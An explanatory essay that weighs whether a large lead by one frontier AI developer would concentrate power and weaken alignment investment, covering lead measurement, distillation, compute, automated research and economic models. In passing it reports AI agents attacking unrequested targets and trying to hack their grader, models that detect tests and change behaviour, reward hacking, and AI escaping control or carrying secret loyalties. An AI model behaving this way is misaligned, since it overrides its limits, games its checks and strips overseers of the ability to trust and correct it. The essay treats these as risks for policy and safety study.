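# Whether a Large Lead in AI Would Concentrate Power and Weaken Alignment Research

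## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Several companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and one of them may at some point pull far ahead. People who work on AI policy disagree about what would follow. Some expect that the people in charge of the leading company could turn their lead into economic or political power that nobody can take back, and that the company would have less reason to invest in making its AI safe. Others expect nearly the opposite on safety, because a company with no close rival can be careful without being overtaken.

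Suppose a company learns from internal tests that its newest model is two years ahead of any competitor's. Its managers could sell access to the model for profit, use it to design a successor and extend the lead to three years, offer it to a government in exchange for influence, or hold it back while they find out whether they can trust it. They could combine these options only to a limited extent, because they have a limited number of staff and computer chips.

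A company in this position is a frontier developer, meaning it can build AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build such models. That count is old, but building them has only become more expensive since. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

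### How to state a lead

The most useful measure of a lead is the number of months the next developer would need to match what the leader's best AI can do today. That is how long the leader could stand still before losing first place, which is what the imagined managers want to know. Nobody can measure this at the time, so any figure is a forecast of the follower's speed until the follower has caught up.

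Test scores are available sooner. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Readers can convert a gap in points into months if they know the usual pace of improvement, but that pace changes, so the estimate depends on which pace they use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has climbed about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos Preview model of April 2026 scored roughly eight points above the model it had released two months earlier, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. A follower would need about six months to close that gap at 15.5 points a year, Anthropic's pace before its Opus 4.5 model, but only a little over three months at 28.8 points a year, Anthropic's pace since then.

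Scores also lack a true scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts them with a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI capability has equal units like this. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some developers track pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two developers could therefore have equal loss and quite unequal products. Measurement is harder still for outsiders because companies already use some models that they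 have not released, as 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration* notes.

Resources (chips, money, staff) are easier to count than capability, but they can be a badly misleading guide to it. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power, but acknowledged that Chinese labs' models were not far behind in intelligence. It is therefore best to use "lead" only for capability and to measure it in months.

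### What alignment is and why it is costly

Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims its developer intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this fails. Developers may state the wrong objective. In reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for good behaviour, capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. The trainer sees what the system does but mostly not why, so good behaviour in training may not carry over to use in the world. Frontier models can frequently detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour in response, which makes the tests less reliable.

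Developers have already seen such failures. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

Finding and fixing such faults takes researchers, computing power and time, all of which a developer could use to build a more capable model instead. As a result, according to Rendall and colleagues, it is faster and easier to build human-level AI without regard for safety than to build it safely. People disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*,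 thinks that getting the risk very low takes many years. If Lifland is right, the imagined company would probably run out of time even if its managers had good intentions and gave the whole two years to alignment.

Alignment investment is the staff, computing power and time that a developer gives to alignment instead of to making its AI more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic considers the figure conservative. It leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, and safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier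 model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A low percentage is therefore weak evidence of neglect. A fall in the percentage as a company's lead grew would be stronger evidence, and outsiders might be able to check it. Anthropic considers computing power among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

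However, the border between safety work and capability work is blurred. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concluded that no perfect classification is feasible. They chose to count doubtful cases as capability work so that companies could not evade a limit by relabeling capability work as safety work. Their definition was meant for pacing, which is deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which capability research takes 66% of a developer's computing power without pacing and 20% with it.

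### From a lead to power

A lead in capability does not by itself give anyone power over other people. It doesn't guarantee market share, since a follower with a cheaper product may have more customers, and a leader may keep its best model in-house instead of selling it. A large lead could produce a monopoly if buyers will accept only the best model and only one company has it. But a monopolist is still subject to a government with courts, police and an army. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and that very good AI would not automatically put its owner in charge of key institutions.

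A firm's wealth may even lead others to take it by force. In an online discussion that Katja Grace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought others were significantly more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with plundering everyone else.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may demand far more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from later attacks.

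Participants in Grace's discussion applied the definition to the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought that a ruthless American government could have dominated the world. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942 and was unlikely to have collapsed after losing a few cities. Grace found American domination plausible but added that any small group inside the country would have struggled to gain that power for itself. Advanced AI could make this easier, because the owners of a large AI workforce would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and its leaders needed those people to cooperate.

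### The argument in four premises

The argument against large leads has four premises:

1. A large lead can arise, and it can last.
2. The people who control the leading developer can turn the lead into lasting economic or political power.
3. They would use it that way.
4. A leader without close rivals has weaker reasons to invest in alignment.

Premise 1 rests mainly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. The first developer to automate its research might extend its lead over everyone else. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback could be weak or die out, which would let others catch up.

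Amodei has endorsed the step from premise 1 to premise 2, writing about the United States and China: "A temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts a bipolar world*). 80,000 Hours illustrates the step with an invented American company, Apex AI, whose models learn in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors' models catch up within months. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex uses its early lead to secure three of the nine seats and to supply the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems controlled by Apex and one other company draft most proposals and filter the information that reaches the other members, so the executives don't need to seize control openly, though they could.

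The story is an illustration and doesn't show how likely such events are. It also assumes premise 3, since the executives want power from the start. But Apex is only months ahead of its competitors when it gains its seats, and it keeps them long afterwards. If something like this is possible, premise 2 could hold with a much smaller lead than the two years in the opening example.

Premise 4 assumes that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In a race to the bottom, developers cut safety to keep up with each other. In a race to the top, they match each other's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example from recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks a careful company has more of this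 influence when it leads. This claim covers a leader's effect on its followers, but not what would keep the leader itself careful if no follower were close enough to compete for its staff and customers.

The half of the argument about power (premises 1 to 3) and the half about alignment (premise 4) could each be true without the other. Premise 4 requires a large lead but assumes nothing about domination. A leader with no political ambition might neglect alignment work because its customers have no safer product to switch to. But a leader bent on domination has a selfish reason to fund alignment work, since an AI that does not reliably obey might turn on its owner. 80,000 Hours lists this fear among the things that could deter a power grab. Evidence of political ambition at a leading company would therefore support premise 3 and, if anything, count against premise 4.

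Opponents of premise 4 hold that close races lead developers to cut corners, because each fears that any delay will let a rival get ahead. They argue that a large lead is needed for safety because it removes that fear and gives the leader time to work on alignment.

Formal models of AI races tend to support this view, and Leopold Aschenbrenner applied it to countries in 2024. He wrote that a "healthy lead" over China would let the United States "cash in" part of that lead for extra alignment work. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, dispute premise 4, replying that he assumes the American government would regard safety as an important goal. They also object that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. This second objection concerns the half of the claim about power, so it would stand even if Aschenbrenner were right about safety.

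### Misuse of power and loss of control

The argument involves two harms. The first is human misuse of power, in which people use an obedient AI to dominate others. The second is loss of control, in which an AI pursues aims nobody intended and humans cannot correct or stop it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei listed AI itself seizing power and autocratic states using AI for repression as separate risks.

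Premise 3 matters only for misuse, because it concerns what people want. Premise 4 matters mainly for loss of control, because neglecting alignment work leaves faults in the AI's aims. Premises 1 and 2 matter for both. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could place itself above all others, but that a superintelligent AI that escaped control might take that place instead.

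Alignment with a developer's intentions protects people from loss of control, but not from a developer with bad intentions. 80,000 Hours describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve a government or an army but actually work for one person or a small group. If the developer built in the loyalty on purpose, the system is aligned in the sense defined above, and better alignment methods would make it a more dependable tool for a coup. Some safety work avoids this conflict. 80,000 Hours gives the example of alignment audits, which make it harder for anyone, human or AI, to tamper with a system's objectives.

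## How far ahead leading developers are and whether the gap would grow

Premise 1 is that a large lead can arise and last. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the leading developers a few months to about a year ahead of their competitors, well short of the two years in the opening example. But humans still directed most AI research during that period, and the main reason to expect larger leads is that this may change.

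### Leads measured so far

Epoch AI tracks the gap between closed models, which run only on servers their developers control, and open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run a copy with enough chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, while several of the strongest Chinese developers publish their weights. Among models released up to October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by three months on average, or about seven points on its capabilities index. For the period since January 2026, it put the average at four months and eight points.

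A difference of one month is too small to show that the gap is growing, partly because the scores of old models change between versions of the index. For example, in 2025 Epoch AI described the seven-point gap as about the same as the gap between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, but in its 2026 table those two models are less than three points apart.

A lag of this kind measures how long ago closed models passed the score that open models have now reached, not how long open models will need to catch up. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap of 2026 to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. An open-weight developer improving at OpenAI's pace would therefore need about twice as long to catch up as the four-month average suggests.

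Individual models can be further behind than the average. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between the 150.0 of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, so by these scores Moonshot was five to eight months behind. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

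Comparisons between countries give somewhat longer leads. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) found gaps of four to fourteen months. Amodei gave a similar estimate in November 2026, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He said that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. Amodei knows Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not those of its rivals. He was also explaining why a six-week training delay was a real sacrifice, which gave him some reason to describe leads as short. Still, Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei, agrees that the American lead over China is nowhere near many years.

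American companies' public models have very close scores, but this comparison leaves out models that are not on general sale. In the spring of 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of its Opus 4.6 but was available only to selected organisations.

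### What public scores leave out

Companies use their models before they sell them. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives separate dates for staff access to Mythos Preview and its release. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks Anthropic probably had Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, though customers first got it in February 2026.

The size of this error depends on how long each company waits before releasing a model. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own after one month, public scores understate the lead by three months. If both wait equally long, the errors cancel. Outsiders would be most misled if a leader stopped releasing models altogether, because its public scores would stay the same while its real lead grew.

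Test scores can also hide a lead in two ways. Some followers tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so their scores exaggerate how capable the models are at other work. And once two models both score close to 100% on a test, it cannot show that one of them is much better. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, within two years. METR ran into a similar limit with Mythos Preview, which could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tests could measure.

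Outside inspectors can see more, but they may not be free to publish it. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable for a company with something to lose, but the evidence outsiders need to judge a lead is often evidence that would also help followers close it.

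Even a company's summary judgements can differ between audiences. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

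### How followers catch up

A leader makes its followers' task easier just by showing that it can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

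Hiring also spreads knowledge, because researchers who change employers take what they have learned with them. But Epoch AI notes that researchers move both to and from the leading developers, and that the leaders can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Hiring may therefore help the leader on balance.

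Followers can also learn from the leader's product through distillation, the industry's loose term for sending many questions to a stronger model and training one's own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation does not take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

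Distillation works better for some skills than for others. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power, though probably not a tenfold one.

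A leader can prevent distillation of its best model by not selling it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley wrote, without giving measurements, that Anthropic and OpenAI had already made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, which were starting to fall behind as a result. If this is right, the public leads above partly reflect how much access leaders have allowed, and a leader could extend its lead by restricting access, without doing better research.

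The fastest way for a follower to catch up is to steal a leading model's weights. It would then match that model at once, however long the model took to develop. It would still lack the staff and methods to build the next model, and perhaps the chips to run many copies. Anthropic delayed training partly to improve the security of its weights.

### Computing power as a barrier

Followers' main handicap is a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. According to Epoch AI, developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with fewer chips learns more slowly as well as training smaller models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, during which the leader would keep improving.

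Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not either. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's access to chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

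The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, however, falls quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. That estimate is based on the most efficient model yet to reach each level, and it includes improvements made after pretraining. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that a few wasteful models drive the result. In the commenter's view, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used so much computing power for their level of capability that almost any successor would look efficient beside them.

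The expected length of a lead depends heavily on which estimate is used. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and never gets more. It can match the leader's current model once the computing power required has fallen tenfold, provided it learns of the more efficient methods. This takes about 15 months if the requirement falls sixfold a year, ten months if 16-fold, and just under seven if 60-fold. Real followers buy more chips every year, so they should need less time.

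One case in Epoch AI's table fits the faster end of this range. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower.

The barrier may also be lower than people assumed. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, concluded that developers with modest, unmonitored computing clusters might soon be able to build dangerous models. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for exceptions and that the strongest models, such as Mythos, could have used more. If so, followers can learn little from Anthropic's disclosure about what it would take to match its best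 model.

### The "Meek Models" argument

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that extra computing power gives a shrinking advantage, so developers with modest budgets will eventually build models nearly as good as the best, even if the richest developers keep outspending them.

Their argument starts from the way pretraining loss falls as computing power grows. In simplified form:

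loss = E + k / C^0.15

Here C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and k is a constant. Published research on large language models implies an exponent of roughly 0.15. Only the second term, referred to here as the removable loss, can shrink.

Suppose a leader always has ten times as much computing power as its follower. Because 10^0.15 is about 1.4, the leader's removable loss is always about 71% of the follower's. If the follower's is 1.00, the leader's is 0.71 and the gap is 0.29. If both then increase their computing power a hundredfold, the follower's removable loss falls to 0.50 and the leader's to 0.35, so the gap shrinks to 0.15. Spending even more would not preserve the leader's advantage for long, because the gap can never be larger than the follower's own removable loss, which keeps falling towards zero.

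The mathematics is sound, but it is about loss, and its conclusions may not apply to capability. A small difference in loss might separate a model that can finish a month-long research project from one that gets stuck halfway. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, and developers have relied on this later stage of training for much of their recent progress.

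The argument also leaves out how many copies of its model each company can run. A company with ten times as many chips as its follower can run ten times as many copies and experiments, even if its model is no better. This hardly matters to an individual chatbot customer, but it matters a great deal if the copies are doing AI research.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic describes the early stages of recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. On a standard exercise in speeding up a training program, Claude Opus 4 made the program run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

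Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on an open alignment problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic concludes that people still have the advantage in choosing what to work on, and that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

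Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its follower when it automates its research, and from then on it moves ten times as fast. The follower continues at the old pace and needs six months to reach the point where it can automate too. By then the leader has made 60 months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the follower is 60 months behind by that measure. But the follower now also moves ten times as fast and will reach the leader's present position in six months, so the lead in calendar time has not changed.

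This result depends on the follower having to build its own research AI. If the leader sells access to its AI, the follower speeds up sooner:

| When the follower gets an equally good research AI | Its distance behind at that moment, in months of progress at the old pace | Calendar time it then needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| At once, by buying access | 6 | 0.6 months |
| After three months, by buying access | 33 | 3.3 months |
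| After six months, by building it | 60 | 6 months |

A leader that sold its research AI immediately would see a six-month lead fall to about 18 days. This gives it a strong reason to keep that AI for internal deployment, meaning use only within the company. But it would then give up revenue that a company spending billions of dollars a quarter on chips may not be able to do without for long.

The example also assumes that both companies get the same speed-up. A follower with fewer chips might move only five times as fast after automating. It would then need twelve months to reach the leader's position, and the leader would keep getting further ahead. So automation alone does not lengthen a lead in calendar time, but it can when the leader also has more computing power.

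### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead of six calendar months could be decisive if progress became fast enough. He was responding to people who expected AI to develop gradually across many competing projects, and who concluded that no project would get far enough ahead to dominate.

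Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would be something "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He then asked how large a lead would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution, and settled on about 30 years. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, for instance, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. The equivalent lead would be three years if history runs ten times as fast, and about four months if it runs a hundred times as fast.

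Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how one project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than all the others combined. Each project publishes some of its discoveries and keeps the rest secret, and it can use everything published plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets is ahead of each of the others, even though together they discover far more, and its lead grows as long as it adds secrets faster than any of them.

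England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks more than a single project does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He saw no reason why faster research would make leaks ten or a hundred times as frequent, since the people and institutions would be much the same. He also argued that the leader wouldn't have to sell its secrets for cash if investors or a government were willing to fund it for several years. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to dominate.

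In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo later described a serious flaw in this argument. He had assumed that a lead would stay the same length in calendar time as progress sped up. But if developers share most of their progress, they all speed up together, and a follower needs less time to catch up on whatever the leader has kept secret.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, while the leader makes 30 secret ones and the follower 20. After three years the leader has 30 more discoveries than the follower, who gains 120 a year and so is three months behind. If AI then makes everyone ten times as productive, the follower gains 1,200 discoveries a year, and the same gap shrinks to nine days. The gap would also grow faster, by 100 discoveries a year instead of 10, but at that rate the leader would need more than 35 years to build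 up the three-year lead that Kokotajlo's comparison requires at a tenfold pace.

Secrecy changes the result considerably. If the world published only 20 discoveries a year instead of 100, the follower would gain just 40 a year, and the leader's original 30 extra secrets would amount to a nine-month lead instead of a three-month one. Kokotajlo's conclusion could still hold if developers shared little, and he did expect the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview and its redactions to METR's report are small steps in that direction, but they fall far short of the secrecy his original argument depends on, since Anthropic and its competitors still sell very capable models to anyone who pays.

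### How much AI speeds up research today

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Two months later, METR made the more measured assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

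METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. These estimates depend heavily on when the speed-up is assumed to have begun. *Over eight months of progress in two* found that the growth rate had more than quadrupled if measured from Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview.

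METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but cited no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests two other possible causes: Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the index, or it might have done an unusually large training run that it could not soon repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which is consistent with it being a much larger model.

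To judge the size of a lead, comparing companies is more important than measuring the speed of any one of them. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic was increasing its lead over other developers, but METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. There is no good way to choose between these explanations until someone repeats METR's inspection at OpenAI and Google.

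Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as they had before AI agents. Coding is only part of research, and Kwa assumed that it took up half of a researcher's time before AI. Under that assumption, a standard economic formula has output rise with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code would let each researcher get about 2.8 times as much done. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may produce code that they hardly need. Kwa lowered his estimate to about 2.5 times to allow for such problems. Some of his METR colleagues dispute that conclusion.

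Researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

More productive researchers do not speed up AI progress in proportion, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

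speed of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same number of chips, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make research only 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require 3.5 times as much work, and the tenfold speed-up in the example above would require about 66 times as much. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, since the formula assumes that extra labour can make up for missing chips without limit. If some experiments are indispensable and can't run any faster, research can't exceed a certain speed, however much AI labour is added.

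This objection makes a sudden tenfold speed-up less likely, but followers could still fall further behind. Under the same formula, a follower with equally productive researchers but a tenth of the leader's chips does research at about 35% of the leader's speed. The follower is slower still if AI systems do most of the work, because they need chips to run on. Epoch AI expects that frontier companies could widen their lead over the next few years by running more of the best AI on their own research, even if their advantage in computing power stays the same.

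## How an economic lead could become permanent

Premise 2 is that the people who control a leading developer could turn its lead into lasting economic or political power. The economic route begins the way any successful business grows, by earning money from a better product and spending it on improving the next one. Leading companies in other industries have done this without coming to dominate the world economy, because rivals copy them, customers switch and governments tax them. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether these checks would still work once AI can do most human jobs. Most of their work on this question is about countries, which are in a stronger position than companies in several ways.

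### RAND's model of a growing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, asks when a temporary lead in AI becomes lasting dominance. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance. Even a leader that is only 10% richer has this advantage if feedback will keep widening the gap, while a leader that is ten times richer lacks it if the gap is closing. Sytsma adds that a leader with this advantage is able to dominate but may not want to, and that the advantage need not last forever.

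The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc of countries. It tracks four gaps between them:

- technology, meaning how capable their AI is
- deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI
- capital, meaning other productive assets such as factories and machines

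Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower. Three of the gaps determine how much richer the leader is:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

If the leader's technology is 65% better than its rival's (a gap of 0.5) and the two are otherwise equal, the leader is about 42% richer at first. Its higher productivity attracts investment, and once capital has fully adjusted it is 65% richer.

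Apart from a temporary head start for the leader, the gaps change over time as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − bottleneck penalty

change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The three λ terms are the rates at which gaps would grow or shrink without feedback. They are negative if followers catch up by copying and investing, and a value of −0.14 means that a gap halves every five years. The feedback terms reflect that developers learn from the use of their AI (β), better AI is put to more uses (ρ), and a richer economy can buy more hardware (μ). The bottleneck penalty applies when the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

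### When the lead shrinks and when it grows

If hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, the lead grows when

β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose copying shrinks the technology and deployment gaps by 20% a year each, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap loses 20% a year to copying and gains only 10% from the other gap, so the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap gains 30% and loses 20%, so the lead grows by 10% a year. This can happen without any AI improving itself. Sytsma calls the loop a development flywheel.

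Scarce hardware breaks the flywheel, because the leader can't deploy AI that it has no chips to run. But it allows a different loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, learns from the additional use and becomes richer still. The lead then grows when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

For example, if β is 0.5 and the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20% a year, the lead grows once μ exceeds roughly 0.057. On Sytsma's scale, this means investing nearly 6% of national income in AI infrastructure every year. Global spending on cloud computing was about 0.4% of world income in late 2025, so this loop would require a very large increase in investment, though well short of a full wartime effort.

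The speed at which capital adjusts gives two versions of each condition, and so four cases:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The lead grows if deployment and technology reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up | The lead grows if the leader's extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The same loop operates with a delay, while past income builds up capital |

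Slow investment gives the follower more time but does not rescue it if technology and deployment are already pulling apart.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. Each run covered 20 years.

The lead eventually faded in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% it was growing, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. In the remaining 51% the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If a leader that rich spent 10% of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

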